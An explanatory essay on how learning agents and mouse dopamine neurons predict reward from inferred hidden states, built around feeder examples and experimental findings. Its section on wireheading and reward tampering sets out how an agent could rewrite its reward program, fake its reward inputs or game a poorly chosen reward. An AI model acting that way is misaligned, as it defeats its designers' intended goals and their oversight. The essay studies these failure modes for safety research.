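# Valuing inferred states of the world or raw observations: dopamine, learning agents and reward tampering

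## Signals, hidden states, beliefs and reward

In reinforcement learning, an animal or computer program (the agent) acts on the world, receives signals and some amount of reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. A signal might be an odour, a camera image or a score. Signals rarely reveal everything that matters, but an agent with some memory can use them to infer facts that no single signal could establish. It can therefore attach value to the signals themselves or to the state of the world it infers from them.

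For animals, the difference affects how well they predict. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a dog that expects a walk whenever her owner picks up the leash. If the owner keeps his car keys under the leash, picking it up no longer means a walk, and what the dog should expect depends on earlier events, such as whether the owner has just announced that the keys are missing. A dog that responds only to the sight of the leash will often expect a walk that doesn't happen.

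For machines, the difference bears on safety. A designer who wants a car to reach an address has to express that task as a number, which sensors and software compute. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies when an agent that maximises this number would gain by interfering with the sensors or software. One remedy it examines is to compute reward from the agent's inferences about the world, in the hope that the agent would then gain nothing by faking the raw signals. Recordings from mice suggest that animals predict reward from inferred states, but this does not directly support the remedy, because predicting reward from a state differs from being rewarded for it, and both differ from pursuing the state as a goal.

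### Inferring a hidden state

An observation is the signal an agent receives at one moment. A hidden state is a fact about the world that matters for reward but that the current observation does not directly reveal.

In a simple example, a feeder is either full or empty, with equal probability, and stays that way throughout a visit. A lamp on the front shows green with probability 0.9 if the feeder is full and 0.2 if it is empty, and otherwise shows red. Given the feeder's state, each reading is independent of the others. At the end of the visit, the feeder opens and drops a food pellet if it is full. The lamp's colour is the observation, and whether the feeder is full or empty is the hidden state.

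A belief state is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to the possible hidden states, given its history of observations and actions. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to compute it: weight each state's earlier probability by how likely that state makes the new observation, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. After one green reading,

P(full | green) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

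A single red reading gives 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11. If the lamp shows green and then red, the agent starts the second step from 0.82 instead of 0.5:

P(full | green, red) = (0.1 × 0.82) / (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18) ≈ 0.36.

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. A green reading multiplies the odds on "full" by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2), and a red reading divides them by 8 (0.8 divided by 0.1). Red is the stronger evidence, so after one reading of each colour the feeder is more likely empty than full, though this is far from certain.

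By contrast, a learner with no memory predicts the average amount of food that has followed the current colour. After green and then red, it predicts 0.11 pellets, because it can use only the red.

| Readings, in order | How often this happens | Belief in "full" | Prediction from the latest reading alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | 55% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| red | 45% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| green, green | 42.5% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
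| green, red | 12.5% | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| red, green | 12.5% | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| red, red | 32.5% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

After one reading, the two learners make the same prediction. They differ only when earlier readings matter, and they differ most when the readings conflict. The order of the readings doesn't affect the belief, because the feeder does not change during a visit, but the memoryless prediction is 0.11 if red came last and 0.82 if green did. The memoryless learner is still right on average, since 11% of feeders are full across all the visits on which the latest reading is red. But it doesn't distinguish the visits on which red followed green from those on which red followed red.

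Most hidden states do change, often because of what the agent does, and the update then needs another term. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, give the general form:

b′(s′) = k · P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

Here b is the old belief, a the action just taken, o the new observation, and k the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The sum over old states s predicts how likely each new state s′ is after the action, and multiplying by P(o | s′) then adjusts that prediction for the observation.

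*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a small example of how a belief depends on more than the current observation. A robot stands in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts out equally unsure among those three and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west (a move into the wall at either end leaves it in place). If it does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. If it tries east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in the fourth square rises to 0.74. The belief changes even though the observation is the same both times, because the robot combines each observation with what it knows about its own movements.

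Kaelbling and her co-authors also explain why simpler schemes fall short. A robot that maps the latest observation straight to an action does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, and can loop forever. Choosing randomly among actions helps somewhat. Acting on the single most probable state ignores the agent's uncertainty, so the agent has no reason to stop and read a sign. If the agent computes its full belief state properly, no further detail about past observations or actions would tell it more about where it is now.

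To update its belief about the feeder properly, the agent has to know that the lamp shows green 90% of the time when the feeder is full and 20% of the time when it is empty. Such knowledge of how the world works and how it produces observations makes up the agent's predictive model. An agent with the wrong model can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still arrive at a false belief.

An agent can use its history well without representing beliefs as such. Hennig and colleagues note that explicit beliefs are difficult to use because the agent has to learn a model first, the number of probabilities grows with the number of states, and many of those states may be irrelevant to the task. They trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a running summary of past inputs, to predict reward from observations alone. The networks' prediction errors were nearly identical to those of a learner given exact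 beliefs. In the feeder example, a device can similarly reproduce the right-hand side of Bayes' rule by adding a fixed amount to a tally for every green reading and subtracting a larger amount for every red one, without anything inside it labelled "full". So when an animal's predictions match the belief-based ones, the match is good evidence that the animal combines its observations over time, but weaker evidence about how it stores the result.

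### Reward, value and the prediction error

A reward function is the rule or mechanism that turns some input into the reward an agent receives. In the feeder example, the reward is 1 for a pellet and 0 for anything else, so the lamp brings no reward, whatever its colour.

A value function is a learned prediction of future reward from the agent's present state or belief state. It usually counts later rewards for less, by multiplying them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. (One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the whole business ends at the next step.) If the agent knew the state, the value of "full" would be 1 and that of "empty" 0, leaving discounting aside. As it does not know, it weights the value of each state by the probability of being in it:

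V(b) = Σₛ b(s) · V(s).

With those two values, V(b) is simply the belief in "full": 0.82 after green, and 0.36 after green and then red.

This weighted sum is exact only where the agent's actions do not affect what it gets, a condition that Hennig and colleagues state for their own tasks. Suppose a dish nearby always holds half a pellet and the agent can visit either the dish or the feeder. An agent that knew the feeder was full would get 1, and one that knew it was empty would go to the dish and get 0.5. At a belief of 0.36 that the feeder is full, the weighted sum of those values is 0.68. But an agent that does not know does best by choosing the dish, which gives it 0.5. Looking inside the feeder first would therefore be worth the difference, 0.18. Laboratory tasks with animals often meet the condition by delivering the reward whatever the animal does.

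The agent learns its value function by checking each prediction against what comes next. The reward prediction error is the reward received plus the newly predicted future reward, minus what the agent had predicted:

δ = r + γV(b′) − V(b).

Temporal-difference learning uses this error to correct the prediction that preceded it, raising it if δ is positive and lowering it if δ is negative. When predictions rest on beliefs, the scheme that Starkweather and Uchida describe divides the correction among the states in proportion to their probabilities. If a novice that has not yet learned any values sees a green lamp and then receives a pellet, its error is 1, and it credits 82% of the correction to "full" and 18% to "empty". The mistaken credit to "empty" disappears over many visits, because empty feeders never deliver pellets.

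Once the agent has learned, with γ set to 1, it predicts 0.5 before any reading in a visit. A green reading raises the prediction to 0.82, an error of +0.32. A red reading then lowers it to 0.36, an error of −0.46. If a pellet then drops, the error is 1 − 0.36 = +0.64. The memoryless learner has the same error at green, but −0.71 at red and +0.89 at the pellet. An experimenter who could measure δ in an animal could therefore tell which kind of learner it was, if the experiment included visits where the history made a difference.

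Dopamine neurons, many of them in the midbrain, release the chemical messenger dopamine in other regions, including the ventral striatum. Researchers compare their firing with δ because of recordings made in macaques in the 1990s, which *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts. Most of the neurons recorded fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not change their firing when a fully expected reward came.

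### Three things that valuing a state can mean

In everyday speech, we say an animal "values" a full feeder if it perks up at the thought of one. That description could refer to at least three different facts about an agent.

An agent may predict reward from the state. The learner described so far does this when it assigns "full" a value of 1 because full feeders release pellets. The reward is still the pellet, and value in this sense is only a forecast of it. If the chute jams for good, the pellets stop, the prediction errors turn negative, and the value of "full" falls to zero.

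An agent may instead be rewarded for the state itself. The reward function then gives reward when the feeder is full, and a jammed chute changes nothing. But the reward function usually has no direct access to the hidden state either. In the formal model that Everitt and colleagues use for such cases, the mechanism that issues the reward works from observations, just as the agent does. A designer can then use an observation-based reward, computed from what the agent currently observes, such as one point for each green reading, or a belief-based reward, computed from the agent's belief state. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea of belief-based reward to Bill Hibbard in 2012.

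A belief-based reward and a value function over beliefs are easy to confuse because both take a belief and return a number. After a green reading, the ordinary learner has V(b) = 0.82 but has received no reward, while an agent whose reward equals its belief in "full" has received 0.82. Suppose the feeder then opens and is empty. The ordinary learner gets a negative prediction error and revises its forecast. The other agent's belief drops to zero, and so does its next reward, but it keeps the 0.82 it has already received. Temporal-difference learning corrects the value function using the reward function, but it never revises the reward function itself.

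Finally, an agent may pursue the state as a goal, choosing actions because it expects them to lead to a full feeder. It may do so only as a means. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward, so an agent that likes pellets has an instrumental goal to refill a working feeder. An agent that values the full feeder as an end in itself would keep refilling it even after learning that the pellets had stopped. Ordinary behaviour seldom shows which kind of goal an agent has, because the feeder normally works.

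A reward function does not determine what the trained agent pursues. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for green readings, and the robot learns to keep the feeder full. The robot may be pursuing green readings, full feeders, or something else that accompanied both during training. Everitt and colleagues avoid this question by defining a reinforcement learning agent as any agent that optimises a reward signal, and their results concern only such agents. Whether training produces them is an empirical question.

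Two studies found dopamine signals in mice that fit predictions made from beliefs about a hidden state: *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (Babayan, Uchida and Gershman, 2018) and *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025). In both experiments the reward was a drink, so the results concern how mice predict the drink. They leave open whether an inferred state can itself serve as a reward, and whether a mouse would work to bring one about for its own sake.

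### Wireheading and reward tampering

Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting on the reward mechanism instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. The classic animal example is a rat pressing a button to stimulate its own brain. Reward tampering is a broader term that covers any inappropriate influence by an agent on the process that produces its reward. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the reward function itself or its output. In reward-input tampering, which Everitt and colleagues call RF-input tampering, the agent feeds the reward function false information about the world.

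Suppose a robot runs the feeder, and a program checks the lamp's color through a camera and awards a point for every green reading. If the robot rewrites the program to award a thousand points, or overwrites the total, it tampers with the reward function. If it paints the lamp green, it tampers with the input. The program still runs as written, but the camera image no longer has anything to do with food. Everitt and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving. They also classify interfering with the feedback used to learn a reward function as reward-function tampering, since this too results in a different reward function from the one the user would otherwise have ended up with.

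A robot can earn undeserved reward without tampering. An empty feeder's lamp still shows green on a fifth of readings, so a robot that only checks that lamp, over and over, will accumulate points without altering the lamp or the program. The designer chose a poor reward, and Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, the gaming of a misspecified reward function.

Whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designer intended. In the mathematics of states and actions alone, nothing distinguishes the reward program's code from any other part of the world that the robot can alter. Everitt and colleagues therefore define reward-function tampering relative to conditions that the user assumes will hold, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. For inputs, they refer to an intended range of variation in how observations relate to the facts that matter. A robot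 stays within that range if it turns its head and so changes what its camera shows, but not if it tapes a picture of a green lamp over the lens.

The two kinds of tampering also need different remedies. Suppose the robot scores every plan with its current reward program, including plans that would alter the program. Rewriting the program then does not directly raise a plan's score, because the current version still does the scoring and gives points only for green readings. Painting the lamp green does raise the score, because the current version gives those points whether or not there is food behind the lamp.

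## Dopamine responses that follow inferred states

Testing whether an animal predicts reward from inferred states or from the latest signal requires a task in which earlier events help predict reward. Neuroscientists have built several such tasks, mostly for thirsty mice. They measure how strongly dopamine neurons respond when a drink arrives and compare the responses with the reward prediction errors that different learning models produce on the same trials.

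### Waiting for water that may not come

Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, gave mice two versions of a task in which water followed an odour after a delay that varied from trial to trial between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds. The water always came in one version, but came on only 90% of trials in the other. When the water was certain to come, dopamine neurons responded less to it the later it arrived, whereas when it was uncertain, they responded more the later it arrived.

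The hidden state is whether water is still coming. In the 100% task, a mouse that has smelled the odour but not yet received water can be sure that it will. Because delayed reward counts for less, the prediction rises as the water gets closer, so water that arrives later exceeds the prediction by less.

In the 90% task, the wait is also evidence. Let S be the share of the rewards that still lie ahead at a given moment, so that S is 1 until 1.2 seconds have passed and reaches zero after 2.8. Out of 100 trials, 90 bring water, and on 90 × S of them it has yet to arrive. The 10 trials without water look just the same to the mouse. Its belief that water is on the way should therefore be

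0.9S / (0.9S + 0.1).

| Share of rewards still to come (S) | Belief that water is on the way | Prediction error if water comes now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The last column omits discounting, so the prediction equals the belief, and the error for a reward of 1 is 1 minus the belief. By the time half of the rewards have arrived, the belief has dropped only from 0.90 to 0.82. It then falls fast, reaching 0.5 when a ninth of the rewards remain. Discounting still raises the prediction as the wait shortens, which counteracts the growing error early in the interval but is outweighed by the falling belief near the end.

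Researchers had explained the shrinking responses in earlier experiments by the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens now given that it has not happened yet. The reward always came in those experiments, as it does in the 100% task, so the hazard rate rose with time. The hazard rate alone does not explain the responses in the 90% task, where the chance of water in the next instant is the hazard rate multiplied by the belief that water is coming. For a bell-shaped spread of delays like the one in these two tasks, that product rises through most of the interval, so an animal that predicted only the next instant would show mostly shrinking responses in both tasks. A temporal-difference prediction covers all the reward still to come on the trial, and this total falls when the belief does.

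The classic model of dopamine responses learns a separate prediction for each moment after the odour, based on how often water came at that moment. Its predictions would peak near 2 seconds, the most common delay, whether water came on all trials or on 90%, so it gives the same pattern in both tasks. Recordings from monkeys had already conflicted with this model. In a 1998 experiment that Starkweather and Uchida recount, Hollerman and Schultz sometimes delivered a reward half a second early. The model predicts that firing will then dip at the usual reward time, because no reward comes at that moment. The neurons showed no such dip, which makes sense if the monkeys took the early reward to mean that the wait was over.

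Poor timekeeping is another possible explanation for the growing responses. Animals judge long intervals less precisely than short ones, so late rewards might be more surprising. Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018) tested this in *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, using an odour after which water came either at 2.8 seconds or not at all. Until then, a mouse has no reason to lose confidence that water will come, so its belief should stay at 0.9. After the odour with variable delays, the belief has dropped far below that by 2.8 seconds. The neurons responded much less to water at 2.8 seconds after the fixed-delay odour than after the variable-delay one. Timing error alone would have produced similar responses, because the interval and the overall chance of water were the same in both cases.

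### Silencing the prefrontal cortex

In the same 2018 experiment, Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida also interfered with the inference itself. They trained eight mice, four on each task, and recorded from dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain. They had made these neurons sensitive to blue light, and counted a cell as a dopamine neuron only if it fired promptly when they shone the light. In one hemisphere of each mouse, they also gave neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex an artificial receptor that let an otherwise inactive drug silence them. They injected the drug on some days and salt water on others. In a test on two mice, the drug cut the firing of more than 60% of the recorded prefrontal neurons by more than half.

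On salt-water days, the results matched the original ones. As the water came later, responses shrank in the 100% task (42 neurons) and grew in the 90% task (41 neurons). On drug days, the 100% pattern remained but the 90% pattern disappeared, and the average response across 47 neurons no longer depended on when the water came.

This flat average hides differences between neurons. In the 90% task, 12 of 41 neurons responded less to later rewards on salt-water days, compared with 24 of 47 on drug days. Among neurons with a statistically clear trend, responses grew with later rewards in nine and shrank in one on salt-water days, while on drug days they grew in seven and shrank in nine. Many neurons on drug days therefore behaved as they would in the 100% task. Starkweather and colleagues got a similar mixture from a simulated learner by fixing its belief that water was coming at 100% in some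 runs. In those runs, the learner kept track of time but never allowed for the possibility that the trial was unrewarded. They had to impair 60% of the runs to match the data, and they suggest that the silencing was partial, since the drug missed some neurons and the other hemisphere still worked.

Earlier studies had tied this part of the cortex to the timing of intervals, so impaired timing was the obvious alternative explanation. When Starkweather and colleagues blurred the simulated learner's sense of time instead of its belief, the pattern in the 100% task flattened too, and the learner no longer produced a dip when an expected reward failed to come. The mice kept both the pattern and the dip, which is evidence against impaired timing. The drug itself did not explain the result either, because animals without the artificial receptor showed the usual growth in the 90% task after an injection.

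The experiment is good evidence that dopamine responses depend on inference that the animal can lose while keeping its sense of time, but the statistical support is modest. The shift in the neurons' trends in the 90% task had a p-value of 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about one time in 26. The drug also didn't change how the mice licked the spout in anticipation of water. Mice in the 100% task licked more and built up to it sooner than those in the 90% task, so a mouse that had become certain of its water might have been expected to lick more. The intact hemisphere may have been enough to control licking. The experiment therefore links the prefrontal cortex more firmly to the dopamine response than to the animal's behavior.

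### Small blocks, large blocks and sizes in between

In these timing tasks the mouse has to infer something from the absence of water. Babayan and colleagues instead made the amount of water on one trial evidence about the next. Their 11 mice received water in blocks of five trials, and each block brought either small drinks of 1 µL (a thousandth of a millilitre) or large ones of 10 µL. A tone marked the start of each block, but the tone and the odour were always the same, so a mouse could only find out which size to expect by tasting the first drink.

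After more than 20 days of this, Babayan and colleagues began adding rare blocks of 2, 4, 6 or 8 µL. By the end, each mouse had had about 4,000 trials of each familiar size and only about 42 of each new one. This rarity kept the mice from learning the new sizes as separate kinds of block.

Two kinds of learner make different predictions on the second trial of a new block. The first keeps a single prediction for the odour, which starts at 5.5 µL, the average of the two familiar sizes, and moves part of the way towards each drink it receives. If it corrects a fifth of each error, its error on the second trial is 0.8 times the difference between the drink and 5.5 µL. The second learner assumes that there are only two kinds of block and uses the first drink to decide which it is in. In the extreme case where the first drink removes all doubt, it expects 1 µL if that drink was below 5.5 µL and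 10 µL if it was above.

| Drink on both trials (µL) | Second-trial error, single running prediction | Second-trial error, block inferred from first drink |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.8 | +1 |
| 4 | −1.2 | +3 |
| 6 | +0.4 | −4 |
| 8 | +2.0 | −2 |
| 10 | +3.6 | 0 |

With a single running prediction, the error always increases with the amount of water, and changing the rate of correction changes only the slope. For a learner that infers the block, 4 µL is more than expected and 6 µL is less. Babayan and colleagues' model includes noise in the mouse's sense of volume, which leaves some doubt about the block, but the error still rises, falls and rises again as the amount of water increases.

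Babayan and colleagues measured the activity of dopamine neurons through an optical fibre, using a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters active cells. The response rose steadily with the amount of water on the first trial of a block, but rose and fell as the amount increased on the second. A cubic curve fitted the second-trial responses best, and of the models they tried, only those that used beliefs reproduced this shape. They found the same shape in recordings from above the neurons' cell bodies in the midbrain and from the ventral striatum, where the neurons release dopamine.

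One sentence in the paper's Results reverses the second-trial pattern, with smaller responses to 2 and 4 µL than to 6 and 8 µL. That would contradict the authors' prediction and is probably a slip. According to the caption to the licking data, mice licked more after the second trial of a small intermediate block and less after the second trial of a large one, as the prediction requires. Starkweather and Uchida also describe the second-trial response as the drink minus the value of whichever block, small or large, the mouse inferred. The case for inference depends on this direction, because larger responses to 6 and 8 µL would have looked more like the single running prediction.

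The mice probably did not mistake the new sizes for familiar ones, tasting 4 µL as 1 and 6 µL as 10, because the neurons distinguished all six amounts on the first trial. Their responses stopped following the order of the amounts only after the mouse had reason to assign the block to a familiar kind.

Other measurements support the belief model less strongly. Anticipatory licking, which Babayan and colleagues had not used to fit the models, tracked the belief model's values better than those from the single running prediction, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.032). The dopamine response to the odour did not favour either model. Individual mice also differed. One showed the rise and fall mostly on the second trial, while another showed it through to the fifth.

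### Choosing between two ports

In the experiments described so far, the mice received water whatever they did. Inference can also affect the value of an action that an animal has not tried recently. Starkweather and Uchida describe a 2010 experiment in which Bromberg-Martin and colleagues rewarded monkeys for one side, left or right, and switched sides from time to time. After a monkey failed to get its reward on the usual side, its dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the cue for the other side, even though it had not yet received a reward there since the switch. A learner that changes values only through direct experience could not have done this, because the monkey had to know that when rewards stop on one side, they start on the other.

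Qü and colleagues studied a faster version of this problem in five mice. A mouse began each trial by poking its nose into a central port and then chose the left or right port. The correct port gave water on 75% of visits, and the other never did. After the mouse had collected between 7 and 23 rewards, the two side ports swapped roles without any signal.

A drink and a missed drink are very unequal evidence here. Since the wrong port never gives water, a single drink proves that the mouse chose the correct port on that trial, whatever happened before. A miss proves little, because the correct port fails a quarter of the time. Suppose a mouse is 95% sure of its port and gets nothing. Bayes' rule lowers its belief to

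(0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83.

A second miss brings the probability that the port is still correct to 0.54, and a third brings it to 0.23, ignoring the small chance of a swap in between. A mouse that reasoned this way would stay after one miss and leave after two or three. The real mice took about two and a half trials to move to the correct port after a swap.

Many learning rules can produce that resemblance, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. Qü and colleagues compared eight models, including one that applied Bayes' rule directly and a hybrid that learned values for belief states. The other six stored a value for each port, and five of these had added features, such as letting the value of an unvisited port fade or correcting values faster when outcomes became erratic. On the choices alone, the two belief-based models and the five more elaborate port-value models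 all fitted much better than the simplest model. Four of those five fitted slightly better than the belief-based models, though not by a statistically reliable margin. The fifth, which also adjusts the value of the port the mouse did not choose, fitted worse than the belief-based models.

The dopamine recordings distinguished between the models. Qü and colleagues placed a sensor that glows when dopamine binds to it in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum. They tested how well each model's prediction errors accounted for dopamine release on trials held out from fitting. Relative to the simplest model, the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, improved by 119 for the purely Bayesian model, 81 for the hybrid and 23 for the best of the elaborate alternatives.

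Part of the advantage came from runs of success. As a mouse keeps drinking from the same port, a model that averages past outcomes predicts water with growing confidence, so its prediction error at each drink shrinks towards zero. In the recordings, earlier outcomes made little further difference if the previous trial had brought a drink. This is expected because a single drink, unlike a miss, identifies the correct port, so older drinks add no information about which port is correct. Some prediction error remains because the correct port gives no water a quarter of the time and the ports may have swapped since the last drink.

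Drinks at one port also affected the dopamine response at the other. When a mouse changed ports and found water, its response was larger if it had recently had more drinks at the port it left. Those drinks were evidence that the new port was empty. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (2024) uses the same contrast and reports that inference strongly and consistently influenced dopamine release in this mouse study. However, the contrast does not by itself establish inference, because Qü and colleagues found that a model with no beliefs also predicts the larger response after a change of port. That model follows a fixed rule, lowering the value of one port whenever the other gives water. It did worse than the belief-based models on the recordings as a whole.

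The Bayesian model performed best, but Qü and colleagues studied only five mice and compared only eight models, so the result does not prove that mice apply Bayes' rule. The recordings also did not distinguish the hybrid model from the purely Bayesian one. Because the purely Bayesian model does not learn from prediction errors, the researchers had to calculate an error for it, by subtracting the expected reward from the actual one, before they could compare it with dopamine.

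### Other theories of the dopamine signal

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that dopamine responses are prediction errors of some kind, and they test what the predictions are based on. Some neuroscientists reject that assumption. According to a theory called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), dopamine helps animals learn which events cause reward. They do this by looking backwards from a reward to how often the cue preceded it, whereas temporal-difference learning works forwards from the cue to the reward.

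The dispute is about contingency, or how much a cue changes the chance of a reward. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained 30 mice with an odour, A, that was followed by water 75% of the time. A second odour was followed by nothing, and 40% of trials were blank, with neither odour nor water. For one group of mice, they then added water to three quarters of the blank trials, with no cue. Another group got the same extra water, but always after a new odour, C.

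Contingency is usually defined as the chance of reward with the cue minus the chance without it. For odour A, this was initially 0.75 − 0. After the change, two thirds of the trials without odour A could bring extra water, with a probability of 0.75. This raised the chance of reward without the cue to 0.5, so the contingency fell to 0.25 in both groups. The backward-looking measure was also the same in both groups, because odour A now preceded half of all rewards in each.

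However, the mice that got the extra water without warning licked less in response to odour A, while those that smelled odour C first went on licking as before. Fullness can't explain the difference, because both groups received the same amount of water. Qian and colleagues also recorded dopamine responses in the ventral striatum of 13 of the mice. These responses fell substantially when the extra water came without warning. The paper's abstract describes them as unchanged when odour C came first, but the recordings show a smaller fall in that case too.

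Temporal-difference learning explains this by what the mouse expected before the odour. No water comes at the instant odour A appears, so the prediction error there is the new prediction minus the old one. The new prediction is the same in both groups, because odour A still leads to water 75% of the time. The error must be smaller because the mouse already expected more while it was waiting between trials. When the extra water comes without warning, it directly follows that wait, and a mouse that cannot time the wait exactly can never rule out that a drink is about to arrive. When odour C comes before the extra water, the wait is followed by the odour and a further delay before any drink, so the mouse's prediction during the wait stays lower.

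The explanation works only if the learner has a suitable representation of the time between trials, and Qian and colleagues tried several. A model with no states for that period predicts no change in the response to odour A in either group. A model with a perfect clock for the whole period predicts nearly the same fall in both groups, because the wait for the next drink is the same. In the model that fitted all the data, the learner's belief that the next trial was about to begin grew as the period went on.

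A defender of ANCCR could fairly reply that temporal-difference learning, with this much freedom to choose its states, will fit almost anything. Qian and colleagues have a partial answer. They also trained recurrent neural networks to predict reward by temporal-difference learning, without telling them which states to use, and the networks learned a representation similar to the best hand-built one. So a learner can at least find the successful representation for itself. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, takes the experiment as support for the temporal-difference account. The experiment counts heavily against explaining the responses by either simple measure of contingency, but it does less to show that temporal-difference learning could have failed the test.

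Another challenge is that dopamine neurons can respond to surprises that have nothing to do with the amount of reward. In an experiment discussed by Starkweather and Uchida, rats that liked chocolate and vanilla milk equally got one flavour instead of the other, and their dopamine neurons responded to the switch. If dopamine also signals errors in predicting flavours and other sensations, it might help an animal build its predictive model as well as learn the values that depend on it. But Starkweather and Uchida point out that dopamine fibres in the ventral striatum do not respond to an unexpected neutral stimulus, which they should do if any sensory surprise were enough. Different parts of the striatum also receive different dopamine signals, so both sides may be right about different fibres. In that case, the evidence for belief-based prediction applies mainly to the ventral striatum and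 the midbrain neurons that supply it, where most of these recordings come from.

Dopamine activity also sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward, even after long training. On the standard prediction-error account, it should have returned to baseline by then, because a well-trained animal meets no surprises on the way. The account may still explain the climb if the animal is uncertain about its state. In *The role of state uncertainty in the dynamics of dopamine*, Mikhael, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that a learner whose senses keep correcting its estimate of where it is can keep producing rising prediction errors after it has finished learning. A climbing signal is therefore compatible with prediction errors, although it does not prove that they cause it.

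### Beliefs, or something that does the same job

Even if dopamine responses are prediction errors and the predictions take account of hidden states, the brain might not hold anything that should be called a belief state. Hennig and colleagues trained networks only to predict reward, and the networks made nearly the same prediction errors as a learner with exact beliefs. A mouse might also come to make such errors by learning only to predict reward.

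One response is that the distinction makes no practical difference. Starkweather and Uchida sketch a circuit in which each neuron in one layer fires in proportion to the probability of one state, and connections within the layer carry the old probabilities forward to the next moment. A trained network might do the same with the probabilities spread across many neurons. If someone can read the probability of each state from the network's activity, and the network updates these probabilities correctly with every new observation, that seems to be all a belief state requires.

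The two kinds of learner differ when the task changes. If a learner with an explicit model of the two ports were told that the correct one now delivers a reward 50% of the time instead of 75%, it would immediately draw weaker conclusions from a miss. A network that has absorbed the old rate into its connections would have to learn again. Most of the recordings described here come from animals with days or weeks of practice in a task whose rules had long been stable, and under those conditions a habit of combining past signals would look most like inference. Qian and colleagues changed the rules and recorded what followed, but the response to odour A fell over several sessions, which could happen in either kind of learner if it had to discover the change from experience.

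In the silencing experiment, the mice lost only the adjustment for trials without water and kept their sense of time. If one mechanism produced the whole prediction, disrupting part of it should have impaired both. The result suggests that a separate circuit contributes the adjustment. It does not show whether that circuit represents a probability or only lowers the prediction slightly with each moment that passes without water.

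An animal also has to determine which states to consider. Many things in a laboratory might matter, and Starkweather and Uchida list several ways a brain could narrow them down. For example, the dopamine signal could strengthen only the inputs that help predict reward. The resulting representation would ignore even large differences between situations if they didn't help predict reward.

### When a reward is only news

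Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, give reason to think that dopamine responses can carry belief-based errors without being what changes the animal's choices. They point out that people behave differently at the weekend without relearning each Saturday morning how valuable it is to go to work. The bedroom looks the same as on a weekday, but people know what day it is and already know what to do on that day.

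A reward can also be evidence about the current state. When a mouse finds water at the left port, its expectations of that port may rise for either of two reasons. The drink may have raised the stored value of a state, as a positive error does in temporal-difference learning. Alternatively, the mouse may have inferred from the drink which state it is in, while the stored values stayed the same. In the formula for the value of a belief state, the first changes V(s) and the second changes b(s). A mouse that has been through hundreds of swaps has little left to learn about how much water the correct port gives, but it still needs to find out which port is currently correct.

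Blanco-Pozo and colleagues tested whether dopamine activity caused changes in choice by manipulating dopamine neurons directly. In their task, a mouse's first choice led to one of two places where water might be available. The outcome of a trial strongly influenced what the mouse chose next, and dopamine activity resembled prediction errors based on inferred values. If those errors caused the changes in choice, activating dopamine neurons at the outcome should have made a mouse more likely to repeat its choice, and inhibiting them should have made it less likely to do so. Neither manipulation affected later choices.

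They reproduced the result with a two-part network. One part, representing the cortex, learned to predict the next observation and so tracked the hidden state. The other, representing the basal ganglia (deeper structures that include the striatum), used prediction errors to learn which actions were worth taking in each state. After training, a reward changed the network's next choice by changing the state that the first part inferred. The network needed prediction errors to learn the values, but not to switch between states it already knew well.

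This makes the link between dopamine and behaviour in some of the earlier experiments harder to interpret. Babayan and colleagues found that the larger a mouse's dopamine response to a drink, the more its licking tended to increase on the next trial. They think this happens because the error corrects the mouse's expectations, and they may be right. But the same correlation could arise if the drink changed the mouse's belief about the block, and that change caused both the dopamine response and the increase in licking.

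The result is consistent with dopamine playing a part in learning. Starkweather and Uchida describe experiments in which stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of an expected reward made animals respond more to the preceding cue later on, as a positive prediction error should. Those animals still had something to learn about the cue, whereas an animal that already knows the value of each state and only has to infer which one it is in may make little use of the same signal.

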